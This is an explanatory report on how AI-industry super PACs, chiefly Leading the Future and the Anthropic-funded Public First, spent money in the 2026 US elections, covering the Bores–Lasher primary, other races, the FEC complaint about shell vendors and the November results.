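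| Count | Against Bores | For Bores | Whose support for Bores it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brown and colleagues, 17 June | $7.6 million | More than $10 million | Groups partly funded by Anthropic |
| Rogelberg, 26 June | $8 million | $19 million | All the AI super PACs that favour stronger safeguards |
| Stan, 5 November | More than $8.1 million | About $15 million | Public First only |

Brown and colleagues also reported that Chris Larsen, a cryptocurrency billionaire and Anthropic investor, had pledged $3.5 million to help Bores. If he paid it through a separate group, that would explain most of the gap between $15 million and $19 million.

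Rogelberg describes the $27 million as money that two AI companies spent, which is imprecise about OpenAI. Anthropic gave company money to Public First, but OpenAI was not a donor to Leading the Future. None of these counts includes former mayor Michael Bloomberg's $10 million in support of Micah Lasher.

### The result

Lasher, a state assemblyman from the Upper West Side, won the primary with 39% of the vote in a field of eight. Bores came second, a few thousand votes behind, and Jack Schlossberg, a grandson of President Kennedy, was a distant third.

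If Moffatt and Vlasto wanted to keep supporters of the RAISE Act out of Congress, they failed. Lasher co-sponsored the act and also supports a moratorium on building data centres, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*. During the campaign, a New Yorker reporter asked Bores for a policy disagreement with Lasher, and he could not name one. On election night, Lasher told the AI companies, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you."

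The network did keep an AI specialist out of Congress. Bores had published a detailed AI plan that included independent safety testing of powerful models and a tax on large AI companies to fund payments to the public. A member who puts AI first may do more to shape a law than one who only votes for it, and Public First lost the chance to claim it had elected one. Whether this was worth $8 million to the network's donors depends on how much they feared Bores in particular.

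### Whether the attacks backfired

Nathan Calvin of Encode, which supported the RAISE Act, told Axios that Bores was polling in single digits before the network got involved. "The backlash from their push elevated Bores," he said. Calvin had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but in November 2025, seven months before the result, Weigel had also written that Bores "wasn't even close to frontrunner status" when the attack came and that it had boosted his campaign.

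The later polling is consistent with this account but doesn't prove it. By April, Bores was one of four candidates who led in polling, fundraising and local media attention, according to Ballotpedia's *Micah Lasher (D) defeated Alex Bores (D)*. Polls then disagreed about who was ahead. But little-known candidates in a crowded field often start in single digits and rise as voters pay attention and rivals drop out. Endorsements from several large unions and from Carolyn Maloney, who used to represent much of the district's Upper East Side, could also have lifted him.

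The money spent supporting Bores is better evidence that the targeting helped him. Public First's founders set it up to oppose Leading the Future, and they probably would not have spent $15 million on one assemblyman if Moffatt and Vlasto had not targeted him. But the money may also have turned some voters against him. Lasher and Schlossberg attacked Bores over his backing from Anthropic and Larsen, and said he would be a puppet of the cryptocurrency industry.

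There are also good reasons to think Lasher could have won without the network's help. He had endorsements from Nadler and Hochul as well as Bloomberg's money, and Rogelberg reported that observers expected him to beat Bores. Months earlier, a person familiar with AI political spending had described the network's strategy as "Defeat one of eight candidates and call it a victory".

But the margin was small enough that $8 million of hostile advertising could have decided the race. Calvin could be right even if the ads worked, because the network's decision to target Bores may have made him a contender and the ads may then have lost him the last few thousand votes he needed. The available evidence that the targeting helped him is stronger than the evidence that the ads changed the result.

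When Axios asked Vlasto about the loss, he did not claim credit and said only that the organisation would keep backing candidates who support a national framework "with strong and smart guardrails". Calvin took this as a sign that the network knew it was not responsible. Another explanation is that Vlasto had little to celebrate, because the winner had supported the same bill.

### The effect on other legislators

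The network's main aim may have been to warn other legislators rather than to beat Bores. Adam Billen, also of Encode, said its goal was to "scare other legislators into submission". Bores made the same argument in an article for The Nation a week before the vote. His campaign went further and claimed that the network's founders had publicly said they wanted to "make an example" of him. Vlasto's recorded explanations are milder. But Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology trade group and was not on Bores's side, told Rogelberg that such spending is partly about "sending a signal to other politicians".

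The race frightened some state legislators. Monique Priestley, a Democratic state representative in Vermont, belongs to a group of about 20 legislators from around the country who work on technology and keep in regular contact. "It's terrifying," she said of the Bores race in early 2026. "We're all pretty nervous." She also said the pressure had made members of the group more eager to help one another. She stayed in politics and was running for the state Senate at the time.

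Fear of the super PAC could still keep legislators from introducing bills, but nobody can measure that effect because there is no record of the bills they decide against. The December ad could also have influenced Hochul's changes to the RAISE Act, which she was weighing when it appeared. But technology lobbyists had been working against the bill for months, and no evidence links her decision to the ad.

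Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative in Utah, is a counterexample, though the pressure on him came mainly from the White House, which had urged him to drop a bill on AI transparency. He campaigned openly against AI super PAC money, won his state Senate primary the same week, and told Axios that he would keep working on AI.

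## Spending, rivals and results in the 2026 elections

The network spent more against Bores than on any other congressional race. Elsewhere, Moffatt and Vlasto's committees mostly promoted candidates instead of attacking them, and much of the money went to primaries for open seats. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, counted $50.7 million in primary spending by Leading the Future and Public First together. Of that, $21.3 million was spent for or against Bores and about $29 million on all other primaries combined.

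### An advertisement for Chris Gober

Chris Gober, an Austin lawyer who had worked for Elon Musk's super PAC, ran in the March 2026 Republican primary to succeed Michael McCaul, a retiring Texas congressman. American Mission, the network's Republican arm, ran an ad that called Gober a "Trump conservative" and a "MAGA warrior". Its closest reference to AI was a line about his support for technology investment in Texas to "defeat China".

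American Mission spent about $372,000 airing that ad, according to The Texas Tribune, and about $747,000 on Gober in total by late February. This was nearly half of all the advertising on his behalf, and he won the nomination.

Think Big, the Democratic arm of Leading the Future, meanwhile promoted Ben McAdams in Utah as having "fought back against MAGA". Leading the Future funded both ads (Koltai, 2026, *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*). Koltai's organisation, the investigative group Bellingcat, analysed more than 300 online video campaigns and found that AI super PACs on both sides of the regulation debate often did not mention AI in their ads.

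Gober's victory shows very little about what voters think of AI policy. Republicans in the district chose a candidate presented as loyal to Trump, and the ad did not mention that its sponsor wanted Congress to override state AI laws.

### Other primaries

These are some of the better-documented primaries in which the network supported a candidate:

| Candidate | District | Spending in support | Primary result |
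|---|---|---|---|
| Jesse Jackson Jr. (Democrat) | Illinois 2nd | $1.43 million | Lost |
| Melissa Bean (Democrat) | Illinois 8th | $1.14 million | Won |
| Chris Gober (Republican) | Texas 10th | $747,000 | Won |
| Jessica Steinmann (Republican) | Texas 8th | $511,000 | Won |
| Laurie Buckhout (Republican) | North Carolina 1st | $509,000 | Won |
| Jace Yarbrough (Republican) | Texas 32nd | Almost $130,000 | Won after the runner-up withdrew |

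The Illinois figures come from Guardrails Alliance (2026), a group that campaigns for stricter AI rules, and they cover all AI-aligned super PACs. Think Big probably supplied nearly all of this money. It had spent about $5 million on advertising by the end of April, including $2.4 million against Bores, and the rest almost exactly matches what the two Illinois candidates received.

The network sometimes waited to see who was winning before spending. It stayed out of the first round of a Republican primary around Lubbock, Texas, where Tom Sell took 40% of the vote, more than double the share of any rival. American Mission then spent about $579,000 on Sell in the opening weeks of the runoff.

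Experts disagreed about the effect of this kind of spending. Paul Jorgensen, who studies campaign finance at the University of Texas Rio Grande Valley, told The Texas Tribune that it would "absolutely" influence what Congress decides about AI. Brian Roberts of the University of Texas at Austin thought the aim was "to elect kindred spirits", because the money went to people who already agreed with the donors. He added that new members may have little say over which policies Congress adopts.

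Given Roberts's point, the network probably did not change many candidates' minds, but it could still have changed which candidates won. In a crowded primary with no incumbent, paying for nearly half of one candidate's advertising gives that candidate a substantial advantage. In a district that one party always wins, that party's primary decides who goes to Congress.

### State offices

At its launch, the group said it would start work in New York, California, Illinois and Ohio, but its clearest effort to influence a state office was in Florida. American Mission Florida, a state committee funded solely by Leading the Future, supported Byron Donalds, a Republican congressman running for governor. Governors matter to the network because they can veto state AI bills or, as Hochul did in New York, insist on rewriting them.

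The total spent on Donalds is unclear, but Koltai's figures suggest a rough ceiling of $12 million. By early November, Leading the Future had paid out about $52 million, including $40 million to Think Big and American Mission. The remaining $12 million or so covered its running costs and anything it gave to the Florida committee.

In April the website Florida Politics reported a poll that put Donalds at 50% in the Republican primary. He had gained 14 points in the Tampa Bay area and seven in the Panhandle, and the site noted that the committee had concentrated its advertising where he gained. The ads may have helped, but other campaign activity there could also explain the gains.

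The plans for the other states are less evident in the spending. In Illinois, the money in the table went to congressional primaries. In Ohio, the largest sum from the technology industry came from cryptocurrency groups, which spent more than $64 million trying to keep Sherrod Brown out of the Senate. For a complaint it filed in May, Campaign Legal Center searched for state and local committees that used the network's main vendors and found only the one in Florida. The network could have paid other firms for work in California or Ohio, but state races there do not seem to have been a priority by then.

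Meta, a former client of Moffatt's firm, backs a separate PAC that spent more than $1.2 million on Texas primaries for the legislature and other state offices.

### Public First

Former congressmen Brad Carson, an Oklahoma Democrat, and Chris Stewart, a Utah Republican, founded Public First a few months after Leading the Future appeared. Public First wants states to keep their authority over AI. It also wants the law to protect whistleblowers at AI companies and to require developers of advanced AI to tell the authorities in advance what they are doing.

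It is structured like Moffatt's network, except that a nonprofit, Public First Action, collects much of the money. Koltai found that Public First Action had given $15.4 million to the Democratic super PAC Jobs and Democracy, $7.9 million to its Republican counterpart Defending Our Values, and $1 million to the bipartisan Public First PAC.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and competes with OpenAI, has given Public First Action $40 million. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a further $1 million to the Public First network. According to Sledge, Anthropic stipulated that its money could not go towards elections.

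That condition is hard to reconcile with the $24.3 million that Public First Action passed to super PACs. Outsiders can't tell whether the condition covers only part of Anthropic's money or the nonprofit raised at least $24.3 million elsewhere. A restricted gift also has a limited effect on what an organisation does overall, because if Anthropic pays for policy work, Public First Action can spend its other donations on elections.

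Critics also say that Public First itself serves an AI company's interests. Bores's rivals in New York used this argument against him, and White (2026), who tracks political spending by the AI and cryptocurrency industries, calls Public First's side a "faction of AI money" in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*. Anthropic does have interests at stake, because a company that already writes safety plans would spend little to comply with a law requiring them, and such a law might slow its competitors.

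But the laws that Public First defends would also bind Anthropic, because it is one of the largest developers. The criticism is a good reason not to treat Public First as neutral, though it is a much weaker argument against the rules themselves. It also applies at least as strongly to Leading the Future, whose donors would benefit from lighter regulation.

Candidates' views on state AI rules did not always match those of the groups that supported them. Defending Our Values spent about $234,000 supporting Alex Mealer, a Texas Republican who told The Texas Tribune that she wanted uniform rules across the country and hoped to write Trump's AI framework into law. Under that framework, Congress would override state AI laws that impose "undue burdens", which is close to Leading the Future's position. Colin Allred, a Texas Democrat, was a better match for the group that supported him, Jobs and Democracy.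 He wanted a federal framework that left state rules in place.

Opponents of Leading the Future have also urged candidates to refuse its money, although a super PAC can't give money to candidates. Candidates can return personal donations from the network's backers and publicly ask it to stay out of their races, but they can't stop it from buying advertisements.

### The complaint about hidden payments

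In May, Campaign Legal Center filed an FEC complaint against Think Big, American Mission and their treasurers about the two Delaware companies that received nearly all of the super PACs' spending. The complaint names Vlasto in his role as Think Big's treasurer. Moffatt is not a respondent.

Think Big had paid about $6.5 million to Lantern Production Consultants, and American Mission had paid about $4.1 million to Summit Ridge Media Group. Neither company has a website. Lantern's only known client is Think Big, and Summit Ridge's only known clients are American Mission and the Florida committee.

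Political committees must name everyone they pay more than $200 in a year. But under a 1983 FEC opinion, written for Walter Mondale's presidential campaign, a committee does not have to list its vendor's subcontractors. The opinion relied on the vendor being separate from the committee, negotiating its contract at arm's length, and expecting to have other clients. Campaign Legal Center argues that Lantern and Summit Ridge fail this test and exist to keep the real suppliers' names out of the filings.

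The evidence for this is circumstantial but fairly strong. The super PACs reported buying polling, television production, text messages, consulting and banking or payment-processing services from their respective companies. A new firm with one or two clients is unlikely to do all of that itself. The complaint does not identify who did the work or who owns the two companies.

In *Ending the Shell Game That Conceals Millions in Election Campaign Spending*, Campaign Legal Center suggests that suppliers may have wanted to avoid criticism for working against AI regulation. They may also have worried about politicians who expect consultants to work for only one party. Both explanations are guesses, though the second would fit a network that spends on both parties.

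The super PACs deny wrongdoing and say they comply with campaign finance law, according to Bloomberg Government. They didn't change the arrangement straight away, and in June Think Big (2026) reported paying Lantern another $357,785 for advertisements in New York congressman Joseph Morelle's race. An analysis by The Intercept, summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), found that the network had sent more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies by late October. The complaint came too early to cover that total, although the two are sometimes linked.

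The FEC could not act on any of this because it lacked the four commissioners, out of six seats, needed to approve an enforcement action. It lost its quorum on 30 April 2025, more than three months before Leading the Future existed, and a further resignation that October left only two commissioners. Greenwood (2026), in *FEC on the Cusp of Regaining Quorum as Senate Prepares to Vote*, reported on 7 December that the Senate was likely to confirm two Republicans that evening, which would restore the quorum.

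The law remained in force during the gap, and the commission can enforce it once it has enough members, as Garrett (2025) explained in a briefing for Congress. The limit for seeking civil penalties is five years, so the commission could seek them over the network's payments until at least late 2030. But more than 300 cases are waiting, and roughly a third of them are close to that limit.

Even a restored commission might not act. It needs four votes to proceed, so a four-member commission would have to be unanimous. In 2022 three Republican commissioners voted to dismiss a similar complaint about a pro-Trump committee, reasoning that a committee has to name a subcontractor only when the vendor merely passes the payment on. Campaign Legal Center disputes that reading and has challenged the dismissal in court. If the new members accept the reading, the case could depend on whether investigators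 can show that Lantern and Summit Ridge did no real work.

### The November results

Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats, according to Stan. Its biggest bet on a competitive race was Darline Graham, a South Carolina Republican who had taken over the Senate seat of her late brother, Lindsey Graham, in July. Two super PACs linked to the network spent $4.8 million supporting her, and she lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat. (White's count, the morning after the election, was nearly $4.1 million.)

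South Carolina is strongly Republican, so the network may have thought it was backing a near-certain winner. But after Graham said in an August debate that "we need to build data centers", her opponent Andrews called her "Data Center Darline". Rouhandeh (2026) reported in *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms* that an ad from a group supporting Democratic candidates said data centres were "bankrolling her campaign". A poll on 28 October had the candidates level at 48% each.

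Graham might have lost even without the network's help, because Republicans were also losing in places where AI groups spent little or nothing. Democrats also won Senate races in Kansas, where AI groups had spent only $81,000, and in Texas, where the industry money came from cryptocurrency.

### Safe seats and success rates

White's *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* shows how much safe seats can flatter a super PAC's record, using Fairshake as the example. A Fairshake spokesman claimed wins in 86 of 93 races, or about 92%. White's slightly different count separates the races by how much doubt there was about the outcome:

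| Fairshake's races in 2026 | Won | Total | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its candidate was a clear or likely favourite | 74 | 74 | 100% |
| Competitive | 10 | 18 | 56% |
| All races | 84 | 92 | 91% |

The candidates in the first row would probably have won anyway, so only the second row says much about Fairshake's effectiveness.

AI and cryptocurrency groups together did worse in the early results from competitive races. White found that their side had lost nine of the twelve races called by the morning after the election, a success rate of 25% at best. But White's list connects Leading the Future with only two of these races, one in South Carolina and one in North Carolina's 1st district, where it had paid to help Laurie Buckhout win her primary. She then lost to the Democratic incumbent, Don Davis, after Guardrails Alliance spent $612,000 against her.

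In that early count, the network had no wins in competitive general elections. Two races are too few for a meaningful success rate, and four other close contests on White's list were still undecided.

The network's better results came in primaries, which a count of November races leaves out. In a safe seat, its support for a candidate changes little in November but may have put them in Congress if the primary was contested. The fairest measure would therefore exclude easy wins in both primaries and general elections, and keep close primaries such as those in Texas and Illinois. Bores's defeat would count as a success by that measure, although the winner had supported the same AI law.

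### The money left over

Leading the Future was cautious in competitive races even though it had money to spare, finishing the election with just over $20 million in the bank. Sledge reported that campaign finance and industry observers saw the caution as a response to public hostility. One of them, Rick Claypool of the watchdog group Public Citizen, said the companies had "underestimated how much the public despises the data center buildout".

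Koltai and others put the lead super PAC's funding at $125 million, but its filings add up to about $75 million. Campaign Legal Center's list of donors almost certainly reaches the higher total by counting Andreessen Horowitz's $50 million twice, once under the firm and once under its two founders. The committee's remaining cash also fits the lower total, since subtracting the $52 million it had paid out leaves about $23 million, close to what it reportedly had.

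### Reactions

Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". It had some reason to celebrate, having spent $600,000 against Gabe Evans, a Colorado Republican who lost his seat. But it had also spent $960,000 helping Rhett Marques win a Republican primary in Alabama, and he lost in November even though his district had been redrawn to favour Republicans. In Fortune's tally of the closest races, which Stan cites, most Republicans backed by either AI network lost. This suggests the results reflected a bad year for Republicans more than voters' views on AI regulation.

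Voters expressed their views on data centres more directly, rejecting them in 40 of 41 ballot measures on the same day. Those votes help explain why so few of the ads mentioned AI, though they do not measure opinion on federal preemption.

Leading the Future did not respond when The Intercept asked for comment before the election. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had already said in October, before the November vote, that AI money in politics was clearly not working. His remark applies as much to Anthropic's money as to Greg Brockman's, but it is notable because Brockman, OpenAI's president, is among the network's largest donors.

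Altman's judgement may be too sweeping if the spending is meant to gain access to lawmakers as well as win seats. Ian Vandewalker of the Brennan Center told The Texas Tribune that policymakers would probably listen to an industry that had spent heavily and could do so again. The network still has money to spend, but it will be dealing with a Democratic-controlled Congress. By Rouhandeh's count in late October, pro-AI groups had spent $18.5 million on Republicans and $11 million on Democrats.
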